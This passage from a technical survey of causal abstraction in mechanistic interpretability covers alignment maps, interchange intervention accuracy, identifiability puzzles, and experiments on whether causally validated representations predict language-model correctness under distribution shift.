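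This is good evidence that the map for the untrained model depended on the particular names. Holding out sentences is not a strict enough test, because the untrained model passed it perfectly. However, the experiment compared a trained model with an untrained one, not two algorithms in the same trained model. A wrong algorithm might still pass when the names change if a flexible map can compute that algorithm's answer from features the model has learned for other reasons.

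### The older debate about probes

Researchers had a similar argument about how powerful a probe should be. If an activation identifies its input, a powerful enough probe can recover any property of that input, whether or not the network has computed it. Causal abstraction has a similar problem when the alignment map is flexible. Checking the effect on the output was supposed to prevent this, but the map can do the computation itself and then put the result back into the network.

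Sutter and colleagues list several solutions that researchers proposed for probes. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues plotted accuracy against complexity, and Voita and Titov counted how many bits it took to describe the labels with the probe's help. None of these settled the debate. One could likewise penalize an alignment map for its complexity. The Pythia results suggest that this would distinguish the trained model, which needs only a shallow map or a rotation, from the untrained one, which needs a deep map. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra IIA justifies adding a layer to the map.

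Another option is to restrict the maps from the start. Rotations could distinguish the two formulas, which is a good practical reason to prefer them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines representations through linear maps that can't make any vector longer, so they can't amplify a faint signal.

Restricting the alignment has drawbacks, though. The small recurrent networks would fail a linear test even though they store every token. Linear maps can also be spurious, as the parasite features show, and in Pythia their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear representation hypothesis for the IOI task because the rotation's score follows the model's accuracy more closely, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Assuming linearity also makes the result weaker evidence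 that the variable is linear.

### Which mappings count as an implementation?

Philosophers raised this problem long before DAS. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that loose definitions of implementation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Chalmers replied that the causal relations between the system's parts must match those in the computation. Geiger and colleagues see the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it applies even when the causal relations match, as long as any invertible redescription of the system is allowed first.

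Their example uses the equality task. A circuit computes Left but separately computes its answer from all four objects, so the answer doesn't depend on Left. If we define a variable Right as (Left = Answer), this redescription is invertible, and it turns the circuit into the algorithm that compares Left with Right. On the input (1, 1, 2, 3), Left is True and the answer is False, so Right is False, as it should be. But to set Left to False without changing Right, we must also change the circuit's answer to True. The intervention on one variable in the high-level model therefore changes two parts of the circuit.

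Geiger and colleagues accept this as an implementation in a minimal sense, because anyone with the map can control the circuit in the algorithm's terms and can change one high-level variable while leaving the others alone. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in situations we haven't observed, or after further training, and this requires stricter limits on the map.

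Their example is a child who can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child really represents sameness, the same algorithm should work for arrows pointing up and down. That requires the child's mind to map the arrows to the right values of the existing variables. Geiger and colleagues argue that this is likely when the representations are "native to how the system works" and unlikely otherwise. Linear maps may therefore be a reasonable choice for neural networks, but Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

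This is a sensible account of what we want from a map, but it doesn't give a way to recognize a native representation in advance. Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the flexible maps are to find. They write that reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true for the algorithm that stores only the first object, but not for the other algorithms in the equality and IOI experiments.

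### What the theorem leaves open

Given the theorem, a perfect IIA from an unrestricted map gives no reason to prefer one correct algorithm over another. It also does not show where the network stores a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement between two models under all matching interventions does not show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

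The theorem does not show that every algorithm will pass when the researcher restricts the map in advance, for example to a rotation. It also covers only the network's top answer, and matching the exact probabilities would require a stronger version of the third assumption. The proof relies on real numbers with unlimited precision, which computers don't have. Most importantly, the theorem shows that a perfect map exists but does not show that anyone could learn it from limited data.

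The fifth assumption, that the network always gives the right answer, matters most for forecasting. When it holds, any correct algorithm predicts the network's behavior on ordinary inputs without an alignment map. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that sometimes makes mistakes, and a correct algorithm can't predict those mistakes by itself. A map could help if its readings distinguished inputs where the network follows the algorithm from inputs where it doesn't. To test this, a researcher would have to fit the map on one set of inputs, leave it unchanged, and compare its predictions with the network's answers on inputs of a different kind.

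## Does an explanation that holds on the tested inputs hold on new ones?

Even with a simple alignment map, an abstraction can pass every permitted test on one set of inputs and predict wrongly on another. This can happen when two features always occur together in the test set, because the tests may not show which one the network uses.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, presents essentially this example. A network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. It copies X₁ to a hidden unit H, then copies H to the output, so X₂ has no effect on the output. The test set contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

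The high-level model is a chain of three variables, Input → Middle → Output, in which each variable copies the one before. The right alignment would match Input with X₁, but the post matches it with X₂ instead, and matches Middle with H. The first six rows of the table are the tests the setup allows, and the last two use inputs outside the test set.

| Input | Intervention | Network's output | Prediction |
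|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set H to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set H to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set H to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Set H to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | None | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | None | 0 | 1 |

The false abstraction passes all six permitted tests and fails on both new inputs. The high-level model is wrong about where H gets its value but right about how the output depends on H, so setting H can't expose the error. Testing where H gets its value requires X₁ and X₂ to differ. A researcher could set X₂ to 0 and leave X₁ at 1, but that amounts to running the excluded input (1, 0). The definition of constructive abstraction doesn't require such a test because, as Geiger and colleagues note, it concerns interventions that stay within what the model does on the given inputs.

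The refusal example from the start has the same structure. If every toxic request in a test set mentions a certain demographic group, and no harmless request does, then toxicity is X₁ and the mention of the group is X₂. A researcher could attribute the refusals to either one and predict every refusal in the set.

### Should an explanation state its own limits?

One commenter replied that the problem is general. The post's author agreed, arguing again that if an abstraction holds on n inputs, someone could build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but gives an output that contradicts the abstraction on input n + 1. No test on the first n inputs can tell the two networks apart. The author finds this unsurprising and thinks researchers should look for assumptions that rule out such networks.

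A preference for simple explanations would rule out many of them, since a network with a special exception for one input is more complicated than one without. But it doesn't help with the puzzle, because copying X₂ is as simple as copying X₁.

Another reply was that explanations of typical cases are worth having, because networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs but fail on inputs that are easy to construct. On this view, the explanation should state the condition under which it holds, here X₁ = X₂. The author accepts that this condition would make the predictions correct but still considers the explanation bad, because it attributes the model's behavior to the wrong input.

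The condition is more useful for forecasting than the author's response suggests, because a researcher who knows it will make no prediction for (1, 0) instead of a wrong one. But someone has to notice the coincidence first, and a set of text prompts may contain thousands that nobody has listed. Knowing the condition also doesn't help researchers forecast behavior on inputs where the explanation no longer applies.

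### How many explanations fit the same tests?

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines its value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does, so whether a researcher can identify the magnetized filing depends on the available tests.

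In the puzzle, there are 16 possible rules for assigning an output of 0 or 1 to each of the four inputs. Four of these rules agree with the network on both tested inputs, so they remain possible.

| Rule | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ AND X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ OR X₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Testing (1, 0) would eliminate two of the four, and testing (0, 1) as well would leave one. In general, if inputs consist of n yes-or-no features and a researcher tests k different inputs, the number of rules left is

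2<sup>(2ⁿ − k)</sup>.

Ten binary features give 1,024 possible inputs. Testing 1,000 of them still leaves 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, rules with binary outputs that fit the results. Most of these rules are bizarre, but the tests alone don't exclude them.

Looking inside the network rules out some explanations but may leave many. In another 2025 paper, whose results Makou and colleagues summarize, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated the valid explanations using both of the usual strategies. Starting from the network, they found several circuits that made no errors, each with several interpretations. They also started from an algorithm, as causal abstraction does, and found that several algorithms aligned causally with the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

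Larger models show a similar problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that appeared to explain a pretrained language model's answer. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some must add up different parts to nearly the same final result. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small differences between these results don't change it.

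That proof also suggests how such explanations could disagree on new inputs. If a new input has a narrower margin, the same small differences could change the answer. Having more than one explanation does not by itself harm forecasting, because explanations that agree on the new inputs give the same forecast. The inputs to test next are those on which they disagree.

### What does each kind of evidence support?

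Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability evidence by Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They apply it to refusal, including cases where a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) succeeds.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: an activation predicts refusal | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
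| Intervention: changing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Changing it affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one successful jailbreak, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

None of the three levels supports predictions about new prompts without a further assumption about what the old and new prompts share. Joshi and colleagues place distributed alignment search (DAS) on the second level because its score describes a set of input pairs. They also say that ordinary patching doesn't reach the third level, which requires a model of everything that stays fixed in the individual run. In a network that doesn't sample at random, the prompt and the weights fix everything else in the run.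 Joshi and colleagues leave open exactly when patching a transformer gives a true counterfactual.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score used language that a reader could take as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. In 12.4% of cases the gap was two levels, typically because researchers had trained a probe and written that the model "encodes" a property. The overall share falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overstatement. Language models classified the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a measure of how many findings are wrong.

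Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed there and fail on the real goal, so it isn't enough to choose a test task that resembles the goal and keep whatever works. In the puzzle, a perfect score on (0, 0) and (1, 1) doesn't rule out such explanations, however many times the researcher repeats the tests.

### Three kinds of new input

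The mildest shift changes only context that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Geiger and colleagues point out that when a model checks whether a price falls within a range, the amounts could be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The high-level model doesn't include currency, so it predicts that changing the currency won't change the answer. But a language model may respond to details that a person would ignore. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes a circuit found on one sentence. Patching it was meant to encourage plural verbs, but on another sentence it encouraged singular verbs.

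In a second kind of shift, the variables stay the same but take new values. In Geiger and colleagues' example, a child moves from comparing faces to comparing arrows. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the variable represented sameness only within a limited domain, so the original test had not examined the general ability. The flexible alignment map that worked on an untrained model failed on this kind of shift, when the names changed.

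The third kind makes the model use another mechanism, and the old explanation may then be no use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this by finding separate circuits for variants of the same task. Across 136 pairs of variants from four tasks and three models, a circuit carried over in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs, including pairs for indirect object identification (IOI) in all three models, neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behavior on the other. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of a new mechanism than a difference in circuit structure, which is weak evidence because circuit searches are unstable even on a single dataset.

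Explanations may hold better on new inputs if they leave out unstable components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) searched for circuits in image classifiers using ordinary photographs, then again using shifted versions of the same categories. The two sets of circuits generally overlapped more when the method left out components that were sensitive to the shift. The exception was a dataset of anomalous images, where the overlap varied widely between categories whether or not those components were left out.

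### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

A researcher usually can't tell in advance which kind of shift an input represents. Li and colleagues' method maps where an abstraction works, using the same swaps used to compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, and choose an alignment.
2. Draw a graph with one point per input. Connect two inputs if swapping the representation between them gives the predicted output in both directions.
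3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist. Put these inputs in one bucket and the rest in another.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The method can't discover a coincidence that holds for every input in the data. In the puzzle, for example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) would fall into one perfect bucket. If the researcher added (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither would connect to any other input, and the method would recover the condition X₁ = X₂ even if no one had suspected it.

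Li and colleagues tested the method on a task in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answers a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. The graph contained only 24% of the possible connections. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while most questions about the middle six fell outside it. The model answered more than 98% of all the questions correctly, so the explanation's failure on the middle statements could not be detected from accuracy.

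A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs on which the explanation had an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%. One that used sparse autoencoder features from inside the model reached 98%. The new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the result shows that there is a real boundary between inputs where the explanation holds and inputs where it fails, but not that the boundary would stay the same if the distribution changed.

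The method can also suggest a better hypothesis. For the GPT-2 small network that computes "(A and B) or C", Li and colleagues started with the final answer as the only variable. Because the buckets differed in whether "A and B" was true, they added that as a second variable. Repeating the procedure on the new variable separated inputs by whether A was true. In two rounds, they recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer but by different steps.

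A third experiment searched Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city, using a version of DAS designed to leave the city's other attributes unchanged. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Those high scores are weak evidence, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a location the model never uses would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups and doesn't represent language in general. A high IIA within a bucket is convincing only if the variable takes different values there, as position does in the Gemma experiment.

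### Bounding the error over a range of shifts

An alternative to sorting inputs is to choose an abstraction that stays accurate if their distribution changes by a limited amount. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) distinguish three standards. An exact abstraction has to hold under one fixed distribution of outside influences, which they call an environment. A uniform abstraction has to hold under every environment, which nobody can check from data. Their robust abstraction has to hold under every environment in a stated set.

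To learn one, they search for the map τ that minimizes the worst average error:

min<sub>τ</sub> max<sub>ρ</sub> E<sub>i</sub>[error(τ, ρ, i)], with ρ no further than ε from the observed environment.

Here ρ is an environment and i is an intervention. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

In the puzzle, suppose half of the observed inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Changing one feature moves an input a distance of 1. Under the paper's version of the distance, shifting a share p of the inputs to (1, 0) or (0, 1) produces a distribution at distance √p from the original. Within a radius of ε, up to ε² of the inputs can therefore have unequal features, and the abstraction that credits X₂ is wrong on all of them when there is no intervention. Its worst error is 1% with ε = 0.1 and 25% with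 ε = 0.5. The abstraction that credits X₁ has zero error at any radius, so comparing worst-case errors favors this correct abstraction even when the radius is small.

This advantage depends on choosing a set that includes the shift that will occur. Distance is easy to define for two binary inputs but much harder to define for prompts, where changing one word can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. The learning method also assumes that the outside influences are independent, and two inputs that are always equal violate that assumption. Because language models don't satisfy the method's assumptions, it is best seen as a template for stating a guarantee.

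### What has to stay the same

The theory of transportability covers when a causal effect measured in one population applies to another. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a respiratory therapy that researchers have tested in city hospitals and want to use in a rural region. Suppose the therapy raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger patients and 2 in older ones. If 80% of patients are younger in the city and 30% in the rural region, the average effect is 8.4 points in the city and 4.4 in the rural region. The rural estimate is valid if the effect within each age group is the same in both places.

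In the standard theory, the two populations must have the same variables, the same causal graph and the same possible interventions. They may differ in some mechanisms (the rules that determine each variable), but the researcher has to know which ones differ. The theory then either gives a formula for the new effect or proves that no formula exists. If an unmeasured factor such as wealth affects both who gets the therapy and who recovers, there may be no formula.

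Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues replace that yes-or-no verdict with an interval. They treat the new population's causal model as an abstraction of the old one at the same level of detail, and learn a single map that carries over all the effects. If no exact map exists, the remaining error of the best one gives bounds on each effect. The interval is valid for every new population whose mechanisms and environment have shifted by no more than a stated amount, even without data from that population. In their tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when the stated amount was large enough to cover the actual shift.

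Applying this to a neural network requires specifying which mechanisms are meant. The network's weights don't change between prompts, so its low-level rules carry over, but the high-level rules may not. In the puzzle, "Middle copies Input" is true only when X₁ equals X₂, although nothing in the network changes. If the explanation is right, changing irrelevant context leaves the high-level rules intact. New values require the rules that assign inputs to variables to cover cases they haven't covered before. If the model switches to another mechanism, the variables and the graph may no longer match, and the theory of transportability doesn't apply.

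Before relying on a forecast, researchers can check part of this by swapping representations between tested inputs and a few new ones. If a value from an arrow problem has the predicted effect in a face problem, and vice versa, that is evidence that the network uses the existing variable for arrows too. The check requires the high-level model's prediction for each swap, but not the network's answers to the remaining new inputs.

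## Do causally validated measures predict correct answers under distribution shift?

Swapping a model's representation of a new input into its runs on inputs already tested can also help predict whether its answer to the new input is correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, turned this idea into a method and compared it with ordinary probes and the model's own confidence. Their experiments are the main direct test of whether representations with a demonstrated causal role predict behavior better than other representations under distribution shift.

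### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of five tasks, they took a high-level model from earlier research and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the network stores that model's variables. They then changed the prompts in two ways that made Llama less accurate without changing the rule for the right answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable | Shifts, with accuracy before and after |
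|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Give the name that occurs only once | Whether that name came first or second | Names of Chinese poets (98% to 83%); reworded question (98% to 71%) |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price is within a range | Whether the price passes each limit | New currency symbol (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Japanese template (90% to 86%); examples all from one country (90% to 78%) |
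| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option | Labels such as "Alfa" and "Bravo" (65% to 60%); an extra, misleading option (65% to 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% to 96%); reworded question (97% to 92%) |

Every method could learn from the original prompts but not from the altered ones. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score is AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

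### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation starts from inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. It replaces the causal variable's value in each with the value from the test input, then checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

1. Run the model on the test input x, record its answer, and infer the value v that the variable should have if the high-level model produced that answer.
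2. Draw k verified inputs, b₁ to b<sub>k</sub>.
3. Run the model on each verified input, with the representation of the variable set to the value it takes on x.
4. Count how often the output matches the high-level model's prediction.

In the notation used earlier for interchange interventions, the score is

score(x) = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[N<sub>L←x</sub>(b<sub>i</sub>) = H<sub>V←v</sub>(b<sub>i</sub>)],

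where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a single source input.

Suppose that in the test prompt, Li Bai and Du Fu were working at a school and Li Bai decided to give someone a drink. The model answers "Du Fu", the second name, so v is "second". The table shows four verified prompts and a set of invented outputs.

| Verified prompt | Normal answer | Prediction if the variable is "second" | Output after the swap |
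|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John; John gives | Mary | John | John |
| Anna and Tom; Tom gives | Anna | Tom | Tom |
| Paul and Jane; Paul gives | Jane | Jane | Jane |
| Ruth and Mark; Mark gives | Ruth | Mark | Ruth |

Three of the four outputs match, so the score is 0.75. A swap with no effect would have left the answers unchanged and scored 0.25. A high score means the test prompt's variable is clear enough to control the answer on many other prompts, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the model is using its usual method. The interaction term (INT) showed that the effect of one representation can depend on the rest of the prompt, which is why averaging over verified inputs matters.

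However, the score measures whether the variable agrees with the model's answer, not whether either is right. If the model had clearly but wrongly represented the answer as "first" and said "Li Bai", the swaps would have reproduced the error and the score would have been high. The method can therefore detect errors caused by a weak or bypassed variable, but not those caused by a clear variable with the wrong value. Huang and colleagues also allow the researcher to infer v from the test prompt instead of the model's answer. That would catch such errors, but in IOI it requires solving the task, and a researcher who has the right answer can simply compare it with the model's.

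The method tests each variable in the high-level model separately, and PriceTag has one variable for each limit. Huang and colleagues noticed that the language model may answer no as soon as a price fails the lower limit, without using the result for the upper one. Swapping the upper result into such a prompt would have no effect, even if the language model had computed it correctly.

A second version of counterfactual simulation uses the average log probability of the first n tokens that the high-level model predicts, so the researcher doesn't need to extract an answer from the output.

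### Value probing

Value probing skips the swaps. The researcher trains a linear classifier on verified inputs to read the variable's value from its representation, then uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast:

score(x) = max<sub>j</sub> P(V = v<sub>j</sub> | representation of x).

If the classifier gives "second" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. If it gives "second" 0.55 and "first" 0.45, the score is 0.55. The value probe learns only to tell the variable's values apart, so training it doesn't require examples of the model's mistakes, unlike an ordinary correctness probe, which learns from answers labeled right or wrong.

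Huang and colleagues expected low confidence both when an activation lies between two values and when it lies outside the region of familiar activations. A linear classifier with only two values can't detect the second case, because its confidence increases with an activation's distance from the boundary, even when the activation is unlike anything in the training data.

### Results by task

Counterfactual simulation scored best on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The table shows 7 of the shifts. For each one, the confidence column gives the best result from four confidence scores. This favors confidence, because a forecaster wouldn't have known in advance which score to choose.

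| Shift | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
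| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Confidence beat counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages and nearly matched it on the Japanese template. It was also the best predictor on the original MMLU prompts, at 0.810 against 0.785. But confidence is hard to use under distribution shift because the best way to compute it changes. The probability of the answer tokens scored 0.931 on the longer passages but 0.491, no better than guessing, when Huang and colleagues reworded the question.

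On the original prompts, an ordinary probe at the last prompt token averaged 0.88 over the five tasks, compared with 0.90 for counterfactual simulation, and outperformed it on PriceTag, MMLU and UnlearnHP. Over the ten shifts, the same kind of probe averaged 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the simplest confidence score, which needs no training.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation also grew as the shift became more severe. In RAVEL, the prompt gave two example cities from one country before a question about a city in another. With Vietnamese examples, the model was still 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

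Part of counterfactual simulation's advantage came from comparing extracted answers rather than first tokens. With a new currency symbol, it scored 0.856 using extracted answers but 0.624 using first tokens, slightly below the best confidence score. On the reworded Harry Potter question, the same change lowered its score from 0.772 to 0.655. A researcher who can't specify in advance what counts as an answer may therefore lose most of the benefit.

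### Is the gain due to the feature or the method?

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in both which variables it uses and how it uses them. To separate the effects of these differences, Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on the causal variables and on background variables, which play no part in the high-level model. The table shows results averaged over each task's two distribution shifts.

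| Task | Background variables | Last prompt token | Causal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| PriceTag | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| RAVEL | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Moving the probe from the last prompt token to the causal variable raised the average by 0.07. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from IOI, and the rest from RAVEL and PriceTag. MMLU and UnlearnHP showed essentially no gain, but they didn't test the effect of location, because DAS had found the causal variable at the last prompt token in both tasks and the two probes were reading from the same position.

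The causal location wasn't always the best place to probe, either. On the reworded IOI question, the probe on background variables scored 0.749, while the probe on the causal variable scored 0.665. The probe at the last prompt token scored 0.444, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

In a broader search, Huang and colleagues compared features from many locations in the model. Many of these features predicted correctness on the original prompts, but very few still did after the shift, and those few were the ones that had a causal effect on the model's answers.

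Switching from an ordinary probe to counterfactual simulation improved prediction more than moving the probe to the causal variable did. On the seven shifts in the earlier table, an ordinary probe averaged 0.72 at the last prompt token and 0.79 on the causal variable, while counterfactual simulation averaged 0.88. Value probing averaged 0.75 over all ten shifts, slightly worse than an ordinary probe on the same causal variable. It did worse mainly on RAVEL, where the variable can be any of 158 countries. On the other four tasks, value probing averaged 0.76 and the ordinary probe 0.75.

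### Does a higher IIA mean better prediction?

If a causal test identifies useful predictors, a representation with a higher IIA should predict correctness better. Huang and colleagues found this relationship on the original prompts, but once IIA approached 1, further increases did not improve AUC-ROC. Some representations in earlier layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly.

They suggest that the model computes these early representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. Suppose a model always checks the lower price limit correctly and makes all its mistakes on the upper one. Swapping the result of the lower check changes the answer as predicted, so IIA is high. But that result is equally clear when the final answer is right and when it is wrong, so it doesn't help predict which answers are right. IIA doesn't reveal this because Huang and colleagues trained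 and verified their alignments on inputs that the model answered correctly.

They recommend choosing between representations with similar IIAs by how well each predicts correctness. They chose layers for counterfactual simulation this way, using AUC-ROC on a validation set from the original distribution. Choosing the best layer therefore required some examples of wrong answers, even though the method doesn't need them to compute a score.

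### What the experiments leave out

All ten shifts change the context or the values of the variables but keep the steps that lead to the right answer, so the results don't show what happens when a new input makes the language model switch to another mechanism. Huang and colleagues also needed a high-level model for each task. For MMLU, which ranges from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only how the language model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. They think this is probably why the causal measures didn't outperform confidence on the original MMLU prompts.

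The evidence under shift comes from one model. Huang and colleagues tested other models only on the original RAVEL prompts, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 in Llama-2-13b-chat, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. They didn't run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required. The method generates the answer once for every verified input, so with ten inputs, a 98-token answer takes 980 forward passes instead of 98.

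The balanced test sets make the methods comparable but don't reflect how rare errors are in use. Llama was 96% accurate on the longer Harry Potter passages, where counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.86. A measure with that AUC-ROC might flag 78% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would catch 31 of the 40 errors but also flag 211 correct answers, so only about one in eight flagged answers would be wrong.

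Huang and colleagues also predicted only correctness. They use counterfactual simulation to estimate whether an answer the model has already given is right. This helps in deciding which answers to check, but it is a narrower task than predicting what a model will say.

### A retest on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested the same two methods on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, then judged whether each program was correct by answering "Yes" or "No". The models were mediocre judges, with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 74%. The main prediction target was whether a verdict was right, as determined by running the program's tests.

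DAS searched the activation at the last prompt token for a six-dimensional subspace that controls the verdict, while the ordinary probe read the whole activation at that token. The retest therefore complements the MMLU and UnlearnHP experiments, in which changing the location couldn't separate the causal variable from the rest of the activation.

Campos and colleagues tested one kind of shift by training each measure on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and evaluating it on different problems in the other two. The table gives the average AUC-ROC.

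| Measure | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the whole activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

In Qwen, the causal measures did no better than the ordinary probe when the language stayed the same, but their scores fell much less when it changed. Value probing beat the best noncausal measure for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a 95% margin of 0.021, and was ahead in all three random splits of the problems. In gpt-oss, neither causal measure was significantly ahead. Huang and colleagues' result therefore held in one of the two models, with a smaller gain.

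Correct answers were harder to predict when the benchmark changed. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. When Campos and colleagues trained on the puzzles and tested on the practical tasks, all the trained measures for Qwen scored between 0.45 and 0.49, below plain confidence, which scored 0.55. In the other direction, the causal measures reached 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence reached 0.67 without training. In gpt-oss, every measure scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

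Where the causal measures helped, they mainly identified problems on which the model was a poor judge. To test whether a measure could distinguish right from wrong verdicts on the same problem, Campos and colleagues compared only pairs of programs written for one problem. In this comparison, all the trained measures in Qwen, causal or not, scored about 0.62 under a change of language.

The causal measures also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct. In Qwen, they scored 0.81 under a change of language, compared with 0.80 for the best noncausal measure. In gpt-oss, value probing was significantly worse than the best noncausal measure for each pair of languages. Much of the signal again came from problem difficulty. On problems in the same language, a probe on Qwen's activation before it wrote any code scored 0.891, and a probe on its activation after it read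 the finished program scored 0.886.

### The subspace, the swap and the IIA

In Qwen, counterfactual simulation and value probing were equally robust to a change of language, so running the swaps had no advantage over reading the subspace. In the Llama experiments, by contrast, the swaps accounted for most of the improvement. The code judge gives a one-token answer from a variable located at that same token, which leaves few later steps for a swap to test.

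When the language changed, value probes in Qwen scored 0.70 to 0.75 on the subspace that DAS had learned and 0.48 to 0.61 on random six-dimensional subspaces, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer dimensions. But the value probe also uses different labels from the ordinary probe, since it learns to predict "Yes" or "No" instead of right or wrong. Training a value probe on the whole activation would show how much of the gain comes from the labels.

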